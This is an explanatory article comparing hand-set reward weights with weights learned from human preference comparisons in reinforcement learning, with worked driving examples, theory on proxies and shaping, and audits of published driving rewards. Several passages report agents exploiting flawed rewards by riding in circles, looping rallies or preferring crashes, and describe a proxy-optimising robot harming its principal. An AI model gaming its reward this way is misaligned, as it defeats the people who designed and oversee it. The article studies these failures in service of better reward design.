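# Hand-Set and Preference-Learned Reward Weights: Which Better Match What People Want

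## How reward weights are set by hand and how they are inferred from preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Most tasks involve several things that people care about, so the reward function must specify what counts and how much weight each thing gets. A designer can set these weights by hand, or an algorithm can infer them from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the inference approach to two groups who independently proposed it in 2011 under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. Many researchers now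 use the broader term reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Driving is the standard example of a task whose reward weights are hard to set by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng chose it because a designer would struggle to specify exactly how to trade one aim against another. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list what a driving reward would have to cover, including progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car.

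### A car with two features

A car might earn reward for distance and lose reward for hard braking. At each moment the car is in some state (its position, its speed, the traffic around it) and takes an action (steer, accelerate, brake). It chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in a given state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run, which here is a single trip.

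A feature is a measured quantity that enters the reward. The car has two, kilometres covered and number of hard brakes, and a weight multiplies each of them before they are added up:

r = w·φ = w₁ × (kilometres) + w₂ × (hard brakes)

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The reward is linear because it is the sum of the weighted features. Each weighted feature is a sub-incentive, meaning a separate incentive for the agent.

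The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = Σ γᵗ rₜ₊₁. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they come. The car example uses no discounting (γ = 1), so only the trip totals matter. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose the designer picks the weights (1, −0.5). Trip A covers 10 km with 4 hard brakes, for a return of 10 − 2 = 8. Trip B covers 8 km with 1 hard brake, for a return of 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. Trip A is better under this reward function.

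The weights determine how much of one thing the agent will trade for another. At (1, −0.5), one hard brake cancels the reward for half a kilometre, so an agent that optimises well will accept an extra hard brake whenever doing so gains it more than 500 metres. The designer may never have thought about the weights this way. Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every return by ten but leaves the ranking of trips unchanged, so the designer has to get the ratio right.

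### The designer's loop

Designers usually tune the ratio rather than derive it. They write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the weights and train again. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. All eight research teams that described their process to them had followed some version of it.

The car example shows how this loop tends to go. The agent trained on (1, −0.5) drives like trip A, so the designer, finding the ride unpleasant, changes the brake weight from −0.5 to −10. Trip A now returns −30 and trip B returns −2, while a car that never leaves its parking space returns 0. Staying parked is therefore the agent's best option until it finds a way to drive with almost no hard braking. The designer then lowers the penalty and trains the agent again. Each adjustment requires another training run.

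Because the reward is being revised throughout the loop, the designer judges the agent by something else. This may be a separate task metric, such as the share of trips that reach their destination, or the designer's own impression of the agent's behaviour. Either way, the designer already has preferences over behaviour and is guessing at numbers that express them.

Knox and colleagues object to the practice on two grounds. The reward function is supposed to state the problem, so tuning it until one algorithm does well confuses the problem with a solution to it. The tuned weights may also suit only that algorithm and that length of training, and designers often train the final agent for longer than the trial runs. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of good performance. They also accept it for reward shaping, which adds reward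 to guide learning without measuring the outcome wanted (a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane, for example), provided the designer keeps this extra reward separate from the true reward.

### From comparisons to weights

If the designer can recognise the better trip but can't say how heavily to penalise a hard brake, it makes sense to ask only which trip is better. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They point out that people often can't demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and find it hard to say how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), whose procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* became the standard one, likewise found that people gave consistent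 comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Learning a reward from preferences starts with a policy, untrained at first, whose actions produce trajectories. The system cuts pairs of clips from these trajectories and shows each pair to a person. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The system discards the pairs that can't be compared and stores the rest with a label for the person's answer, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip.

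Next comes a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in returns:

Pr(B over A) = exp G(B) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(B) − G(A))))

When two options have equal returns, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. As the gap between their returns grows, the probability that the person prefers the higher-return option approaches 1. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. The model treats a person's choices as noisy readings of summed reward, but this only approximates how people choose. Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

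Fitting then means finding the weights under which the recorded choices were as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 if the person chose B and 0 if the person chose A:

loss = −Σ [ y log Pr(B over A) + (1 − y) log Pr(A over B) ]

In the car example, a person watches both trips and prefers B. Under the designer's weights the returns were 8 for A and 7.5 for B, so the model had given that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), about 0.38. For a linear reward, each weight moves by the step size, times the probability the model had given to the rejected trip, times the difference in that feature (preferred trip minus rejected trip). The step size here is 0.1, and the model had given A a probability of 0.62. Trip B has 2 fewer kilometres and 3 fewer hard brakes than trip A, so the distance weight moves by 0.1 × 0.62 × (−2) ≈ −0.12 and the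 brake weight by 0.1 × 0.62 × (−3) ≈ −0.19. The new weights are about (0.88, −0.69), and the probability of B rises to 0.58.

The distance weight also fell because trip B was shorter, though the person may have nothing against distance. A single comparison can't distinguish a driver who hates braking from one who is in no hurry. It shows only that this person would give up more than two thirds of a kilometre to avoid a hard brake, since otherwise they would not have preferred B. Another comparison can separate the two explanations. Suppose trip C covers 10 km with 1 hard brake, so that it differs from B only in distance. If the person prefers C to B, the next step raises the distance weight again and leaves the brake weight unchanged.

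| Trip | Kilometres | Hard brakes | Return at (1, −0.5) | Return at (0.88, −0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |

The inferred weights depend on choices made by the people who run this procedure, including the choice of loss, as well as on the comparisons. Under cross-entropy, a comparison that the model gets badly wrong still influences the weights at nearly full strength. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a different loss, Soft-TAC, which reduces the influence of such comparisons towards zero. They reason that many of these comparisons are labelling errors or depend on something that the features don't capture. They used both losses to fit the weight on track progress in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, with the same 1,429 comparisons (lap times,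 not people, decided which drive won). Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, and Soft-TAC gave 7.0.

Once the reward is fitted, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the practical benefits of separating these steps: standard supervised learning can fit the reward, researchers can examine the reward before any agent optimises it, and the agent can practise on an unlimited number of unlabelled trips.

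The cycle then usually repeats, because a better policy visits situations that the early clips never showed, where the fitted reward is a guess. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Comparing new clips from the current policy fixes much of this, but each comparison takes a person's time, so the choice of pairs matters. Sadigh and colleagues had the algorithm construct the question whose answer would rule out the largest share of the remaining possible weights. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some of their tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

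### Weights, features or the whole reward

"Learned reward" covers three rather different things, and it is easy to credit one with the success of another.

In the narrowest version, used in the car example, a person chooses the features and the algorithm fits only the weights. Abbeel and Ng made the same assumption, a linear combination of known features, when they inferred rewards from an expert's demonstrations. Muslimani and colleagues used it in Gran Turismo 7 and in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. The Lunar Lander reward has eight features, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashes, and the team fitted all eight weights from 148 comparisons by one person. Because the designer and the algorithm work with the same features, this version gives the cleanest test of whose weights are better. The result is also easy to interpret,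 since dividing 0.69 by 0.88 shows that the penalty for a hard brake is now equivalent to about 0.8 km. But the weights can't account for features the designer left out. If the person preferred trip B because trip A passed too close to a cyclist, no weights on distance and braking can express that, and the fit will wrongly attribute the preference to braking.

Some methods in robotics therefore learn features along with the weights. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm adds terms to the designer's list and adjusts them to fit the comparisons. The car's reward might gain a term that distinguishes braking for a pedestrian from braking out of impatience, which the designer's simple count treats as the same.

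The most general version replaces the list of weighted features with a reward model, a neural network that takes in the raw state and action and outputs a number. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari games and simulated robots, and Muslimani and colleagues did it for two simulated robots, Hopper (a one-legged jumper) and Reacher (an arm that reaches for a target). The Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss carry over unchanged, but they now fit thousands of network parameters instead of two or eight weights. As a result, nobody can look up how heavily the model penalizes a hard brake. The model also needs more data. For Hopper and Reacher, the team fitted each person's model to several thousand pairs, which they derived from that person's ratings of 113 to 159 clips. When a neural reward model outperforms a hand-written formula, the hand-set weights may not be the cause, because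 the formula may have lacked the right features.

### Three meanings of "better"

To ask whether learned weights are better than hand-set ones is to ask one of three questions, and the answers can differ.

One is whether the reward function ranks behaviour as people do. Knox and colleagues use this as a basic check: find two trajectories on whose order people agree, and see whether the returns agree too. A single reversed pair exposes a flaw, though it doesn't give the size of the problem. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs from a set of trajectories, the reward function orders the same pairs by their returns, and TAC measures the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, a standard correlation between rankings that corrects for ties:

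TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ counts those that only the person ties. The score ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement). If the car's passenger ranks the trips C, B, A and the designer's weights rank them C, A, B, the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so TAC is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. After the single gradient step, the rankings agree on all three pairs and TAC is 1.

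Older measures of a reward function's quality computed its distance from the true reward function. This works for research on toy problems but not for a designer, who doesn't have the true reward. TAC needs only the person's choices. Because it depends only on the order of the returns, it is unaffected by irrelevant changes to the reward function, such as multiplying all weights by the same positive number. Potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an infinite trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this invariance holds exactly when the trajectories in each comparison share the same distribution of starting states.

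TAC depends on which trajectories the person sees, so trips on an empty motorway will not reveal a bad weight on braking in town. Muslimani and colleagues advise showing qualitatively different behaviours, and found that, in a small grid-world, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. TAC also counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, so a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4 and ranks above staying parked. A person would presumably reverse that pair and agree with the other five. The resulting TAC of 0.67 looks respectable even though the one disagreement is about a dangerous policy.

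How well a trained policy scores on a task metric depends both on the ranking and on whether an agent can learn from the reward. Muslimani and colleagues had eleven practitioners set the Lunar Lander weights by hand, then trained agents on each set and recorded how often they landed on the pad. Agents trained on one set of weights with a TAC of 0.62 landed every time, while those trained on another with a TAC of 0.68 never did. A third participant put 1,000 on a safe landing and zero on everything else. These weights ranked the expert's pairs quite well (TAC 0.73), but agents landed on the pad in only about 17% of runs, probably because an untrained lander almost never lands safely by chance and so rarely receives any reward.

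A task metric can't settle whether people approve of the trained policy when they watch it, because somebody wrote the metric by hand too. The standard benchmark rewards for simulated robots, for example, penalise large motor torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their versions because a person watching a video can't see torque. They reported the agent's score on tasks that had a known reward function. For tasks without one, such as training a simulated robot to do backflips, they stated the goal in plain language and had a person judge how well the behaviour met it. They considered these the tasks for which the method would be useful in practice.

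Studies do not always keep these meanings apart. Some generate "preferences" with a formula instead of asking people, so agreement with those preferences is agreement with the formula. Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories in their 2025 user study by the task metric, as a stand-in for a domain expert. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

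## What theory says about interacting weights and about preferences

### Changing one weight changes every trade-off

Suppose the car's designer adds a third feature, the number of times the car passes a cyclist too closely, and sets the weights at 1 per kilometre, −0.5 per hard brake and −2 per close pass. A close pass lowers the reward as much as four hard brakes, so a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road will brake hard if it has to. The passengers dislike the jolting, and the designer changes the brake weight to −3. A hard brake now lowers the reward more than a close pass does, so the car passes the cyclist too closely instead of braking, even though the weight on close passes hasn't changed.

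Because only the ratios between weights matter, changing one weight changes how its feature trades off against every other feature. With ten features, one adjustment changes nine trade-offs, and the designer probably had only one in mind.

### A balanced policy that no weights select

A designer can also keep changing a ratio with no effect, then see everything change at once. Suppose the car can drive in only three ways, which score as follows on speed and comfort.

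| Policy | Speed | Comfort | Total at weights (0.49, 0.51) | Total at weights (0.51, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

If the two weights add up to 1, every speed weight below 0.5 produces the gentle car and every speed weight above 0.5 produces the fast one. A designer who raises the speed weight in small steps keeps getting the same gentle car until the weight passes 0.5, and then gets a car with no comfort.

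The balanced policy never scores highest under a weighted sum. With non-negative weights a on speed and b on comfort, the fast policy scores 10a, the gentle one 10b and the balanced one 4a + 4b. The better of the two extremes scores at least their average, 5a + 5b, which is more than 4a + 4b unless both weights are zero. Yet neither extreme beats the balanced policy on both speed and comfort, so it is on what economists call the Pareto front, the set of policies that no alternative beats on both. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums can reach only the convex parts of this front. The balanced policy is in a non-convex part, below the straight line that joins the two extremes.

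This objection to weighted sums applies only to someone who wants every trip balanced, such as a passenger who must arrive on time and not feel sick on the same journey. A car that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the fast and the gentle policy averages 5 on speed and 5 on comfort, which beats the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both. Someone who cares about averages over many trips, such as a fleet operator, therefore has no reason to want the balanced policy.

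That passenger needs a different kind of objective, and Roy describes two. One is a nonlinear utility function, which is awkward for many reinforcement learning algorithms because they rely on rewards adding up. The other is a constraint, which sets a minimum for one objective while the agent maximises another. The minimum has to apply to each trip, because a constraint on the average can still rule in favour of the wrong policy. If the designer asks for the most speed compatible with an average comfort of 4, a car that drives fast on 60% of days and gently on the rest meets the constraint and, with an average speed score of 6, again beats the balanced policy.

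Inferring the weights from comparisons doesn't help either. The passenger prefers the balanced trip to both the fast one and the gentle one, and no non-negative weights reproduce both choices. If the algorithm may use negative weights, it will find some that do. With weights of −1 for speed and −1 for comfort, the balanced trip scores −8 and the other two score −10, but the best possible trip is then slow and uncomfortable. The designer would have to add a feature, such as the lower of a trip's speed and comfort scores, before the comparisons could yield sensible weights.

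### What a weight is worth over a whole run

A weight is a price per occurrence, but the agent optimises a total. For a linear reward, the expected return of a policy is

expected return = Σ wᵢ μᵢ, where μᵢ = E[Σ γᵗ φᵢ(t)]

Here μᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i over a run under the policy. It depends on how often and how soon the agent visits states where the feature occurs. A small weight on something that happens every second can therefore outweigh a large weight on something that happens once, which designers tend to miss when they compare only the sizes of the weights.

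Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a bicycle that an agent must balance and ride to a distant goal. If the designer rewards balancing as well as arrival, the accumulated balancing reward may eclipse the reward for arriving. A short calculation gives the point at which this happens. Let the agent earn c for every step it stays upright and R when it reaches the goal, which ends the ride, and suppose that it never falls. Arriving at step T gives a return of

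c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀR

while riding around for ever gives c/(1 − γ). The difference is γᵀ(R − c/(1 − γ)), so arriving is worthwhile only if R is larger than c/(1 − γ).

With c = 1 and R = 500, the answer depends only on the discount factor. The threshold is 100 at γ = 0.99, so the optimal agent rides to the goal, but it rises to 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the optimal agent never arrives. A designer might raise γ to make the agent plan further ahead without realising that this also changes how much the two weights count relative to each other.

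### Shaping bonuses and circling

A bonus meant only to guide learning can go wrong in a similar way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) contain a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal beyond the last position gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this long enough collects more than the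 reward for reaching the goal.

The bonus is harmful only when it is too large relative to another weight, the penalty for each move. If the bonus is more than twice that penalty, the agent gains reward by going back and forth. A bonus of 1.5 is harmless when the penalty is 1, but becomes harmful if the designer later cuts the penalty to 0.5. The Brown slides suggest that careful scaling might prevent such problems, but describe it as tricky in practice.

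*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, needs no such care. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward along the row still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

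The general proof uses Q*(s, a), the best expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q* and rearranges it to show that Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the corresponding quantity for the shaped reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use it safely. Published driving rewards have nevertheless included other kinds of bonuses.

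This guarantee covers only which policies are optimal. A textbook from the University of Queensland points out that potential-based shaping can lengthen training as well as shorten it. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need for a learning algorithm, so in practice designers use an estimate. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step costs 1, Klassen describes using the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Because this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it also preserves any flaws in the original reward.

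### Leaving something out

So far the reward function has included everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when it leaves something out. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a constraint forces trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy, an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and keeps raising the proxy's value as far as the constraint allows.

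One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality will raise each of those to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. Changing the relative weights of revenue and engagement quality changes the split between them, but diversity and well-being still fall to 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually made the person worse off.

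As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute therefore ends up at its minimum.

In the recommender example the loss is finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be as large as one likes if two conditions hold:

- For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this.
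- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Then, for any level of utility, however low, there is a minimum for the omitted attribute low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings the person's utility to that level or below. This holds for every proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, and for every optimisation algorithm. The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, there is a proxy that a robot can optimise without limit while the person's utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

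The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the robot optimises the proxy to its limit and that nobody changes the proxy along the way. If the worst case for the omitted attribute is mild, such as a slightly stuffy car, the damage is mild too. The theorem also doesn't establish how much optimisation is too much. In the recommender example, utility rose at first, and a real agent might stop while it is still rising. Only experiments can show where the turning point lies for a particular task.

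Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, and the proxy values the others as the person does, then any improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. Unfortunately, the robot must then protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in the proxy then improve true utility, provided the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. A robot without this restriction could do unlimited damage for a tiny gain, and in the worst case the person can do no better than switch it off immediately.

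The second remedy lends some support both to the designer's loop of training, watching and adjusting and to collecting new comparisons during training. But the person has to be able to change which features the reward includes, and retuning the same three weights doesn't allow that, whether a designer or an algorithm retunes them.

More data doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from the orders they give. If the robot's model lacks a property the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions indefinitely with some positive probability. The same is true of the two-feature car, whose model leaves out cyclists, however many comparisons it gets.

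### What comparisons can reveal

A neural reward model that takes in enough of the state avoids the problem of a short feature list, since it can in principle represent any function of that state. Even then, several reward functions may fit the same choices equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains after infinitely many comparisons, for environments with finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions have the same optimal policies.

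One of their results is that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than a person who doesn't. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher return reveals only the order of the returns. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals how far apart the returns are. If a person picks the better clip 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1, and at 88% they differ by 2. If people compared every possible pair of clips infinitely many times, including clips of different lengths, these frequencies would determine the reward for every step that can occur in the environment.

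Comparisons of whole runs from the start leave slightly more of the reward function undetermined. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the comparisons, as long as the potential is the same at every starting state, and the comparisons give no information about rewards for steps that no run can reach. Neither ambiguity affects which policies are optimal in that environment.

Even error-free comparisons can fail to show which action is better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with two actions. The safe one always earns 0, and the risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. A person who never errs prefers the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action averages −0.5 with a prize of 9 and 0.5 with a prize of 11, so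 the safe action is better in the first case and the risky one in the second.

In theory, how often the person makes mistakes reveals how much the prize is worth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person would wrongly pick the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Nobody collects enough comparisons to detect the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on infinite data and on the exact form of the noise.

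It may be better to ask whether the person would take the safe outcome or a coin toss between the prize and the loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough choices between such lotteries determine the reward up to positive scaling and the two harmless gaps above. Showing a person many runs of each policy comes closer to offering this kind of choice than showing one clip of each.

### Judging a clip by its reward or by its regret

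All of this assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and they doubt that people judge this way. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for a terrible crash when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes such a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

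If they do, an algorithm that assumes partial return will change the weight on scraping walls in the wrong direction. The preferred clip has one more scrape than the rejected clip, so the gradient step from the two-feature car example would raise that weight.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best available:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

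A clip's regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. An optimal action adds zero to the sum, and any other action adds a positive amount. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum simplifies to V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)), so regret depends on the state the agent ends in as well as the rewards it collects during the clip.

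Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five moves away, so V* is −5 at the start. From there, one clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either clip. The first clip ends three moves from the goal, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference in regret instead predicts that the person picks the first clip about 98% of the time.

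Knox and colleagues prove that preferences generated by regret identify the set of optimal policies. They assume that every pair of clips of some fixed length appears infinitely often, that the person picks the clip with less regret more than half the time, and that ties split evenly. The algorithm may choose any reward function and any discount factor, and it finds the best fit exactly. The proof then has four steps:

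1. The true reward function is one of the candidates, so the best fit must reproduce the person's choice probabilities for every pair of clips.
2. The fitted and true reward functions therefore rank all clips in the same order of regret.
3. Regret can't be less than zero, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. The clips at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and both reward functions have the same optimal clips.
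4. These clips contain every optimal action in every state. Both reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions, and so the same optimal policies.

The argument holds even if the person never makes a mistake. In the prize example, a person who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even when that action loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

Step 3 fails for partial return because the clip with the highest total reward may include suboptimal actions. Besides the prize example, Knox and colleagues identify two cases in which partial return doesn't determine the optimal policies, and noise doesn't help in either case.

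The first arises when runs can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparison fits equally well with or without the constant. But the constant can reverse what the agent does. An agent that receives −1 for each step hurries to the goal. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the agent then stays away from the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues report that partial return did catastrophically badly in grid worlds of this kind until they added a workaround. Researchers often avoid the issue by making every run equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did.

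This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, whose strongest result assumes that people also compare clips of different lengths. Comparing a single step with no step at all would show whether the step's reward is positive or negative. The algorithms in common use compare only clips of equal length, so they don't get this information.

The other case is clips with only one step, which is how researchers usually treat a language model's responses. Discounting has no effect within a single step, so choices between such clips carry no information about the discount factor, even though changing the factor can change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the factor is known.

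Regret-based preferences also have a weakness when the learned reward will be used in a new environment. Suppose one in ten overtaking attempts on a wet road ends in a skid. One reward function gives 2 for a clean pass and −8 for a skid, another gives 1 for either, and both give 0 for staying behind. Overtaking averages 1 under both, so every action has the same regret and regret-based preferences cannot distinguish the two functions. On ice, where half the attempts end in a skid, overtaking averages −3 under the first and still 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data with this kind of ambiguity can take essentially any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. The theorem about regret therefore gives a guarantee only for the environment in which people made their comparisons. If people judged by outcomes instead, comparing a clean pass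 with a skid would distinguish the two reward functions.

Whether people judge by regret is an empirical question. They would have to recognise good play, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely for people who don't know the task well. They would also have to ignore luck, so that buying a lottery ticket remains a poor choice even when it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that the instructions they receive influence which they do. Regret is also hard to compute, because it depends on the best return available under each candidate reward function. The proof assumes that the algorithm calculates this return exactly, but Knox and colleagues approximated it in their experiments.

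To compare the two models on real choices, the researchers had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare clips from a delivery game played on a grid of roads. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and rewards fitted under the regret model led to policies that scored higher on the game's true reward. But no move in the game involved chance, so the experiment couldn't test whether people forgive bad luck.

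## Audits of published reward functions and reports of failures

### Nineteen papers on driving

Published reward functions contain the kinds of mistake that theory predicts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, plus some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They then arbitrarily chose ten to examine closely. This usually meant writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor and time step, and the conditions that end a run.

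Thirteen of the 19 reward functions included reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for changing lanes, for turning the steering wheel or for leaving the centre of the lane. These rewards and penalties usually favour good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

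Eight of these 13 reward functions were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would. Only one discussed side effects, and it reported that its racing cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

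Knox and colleagues also compared the returns of two trips whose order should be uncontroversial. On one, the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination. On the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions (collisions appeared to be impossible in the remaining task). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. Four of the nine show how the numbers work out:

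| Task | Penalty for a collision | Return for arriving | Return for staying parked | Return for crashing halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the simulator CARLA | 0.00002 for total damage | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 |
| Town driving | 50 | 549.6 | −3,711.2 | 174.8 |
| Turn at an intersection | 10 | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |

The roundabout and the intersection have the same collision penalty, but a crash ranks below staying parked only at the intersection. On the roundabout, a car at the most rewarding speed earns about 49 per second, so it makes up for the penalty in a fifth of a second. At the intersection, the car earns nothing for moving and only 1 for arriving. In CARLA, the car earns 1 for every metre of progress, and a crash that wrecks it and leaves it in the wrong lane subtracts about 2 in total, the reward for two metres of progress.

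The town-driving reward fails for a different reason. It deducts thousands of points from a parked car, mostly for not matching its target speed. The collision penalty would have to be nearly 80 times as large for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

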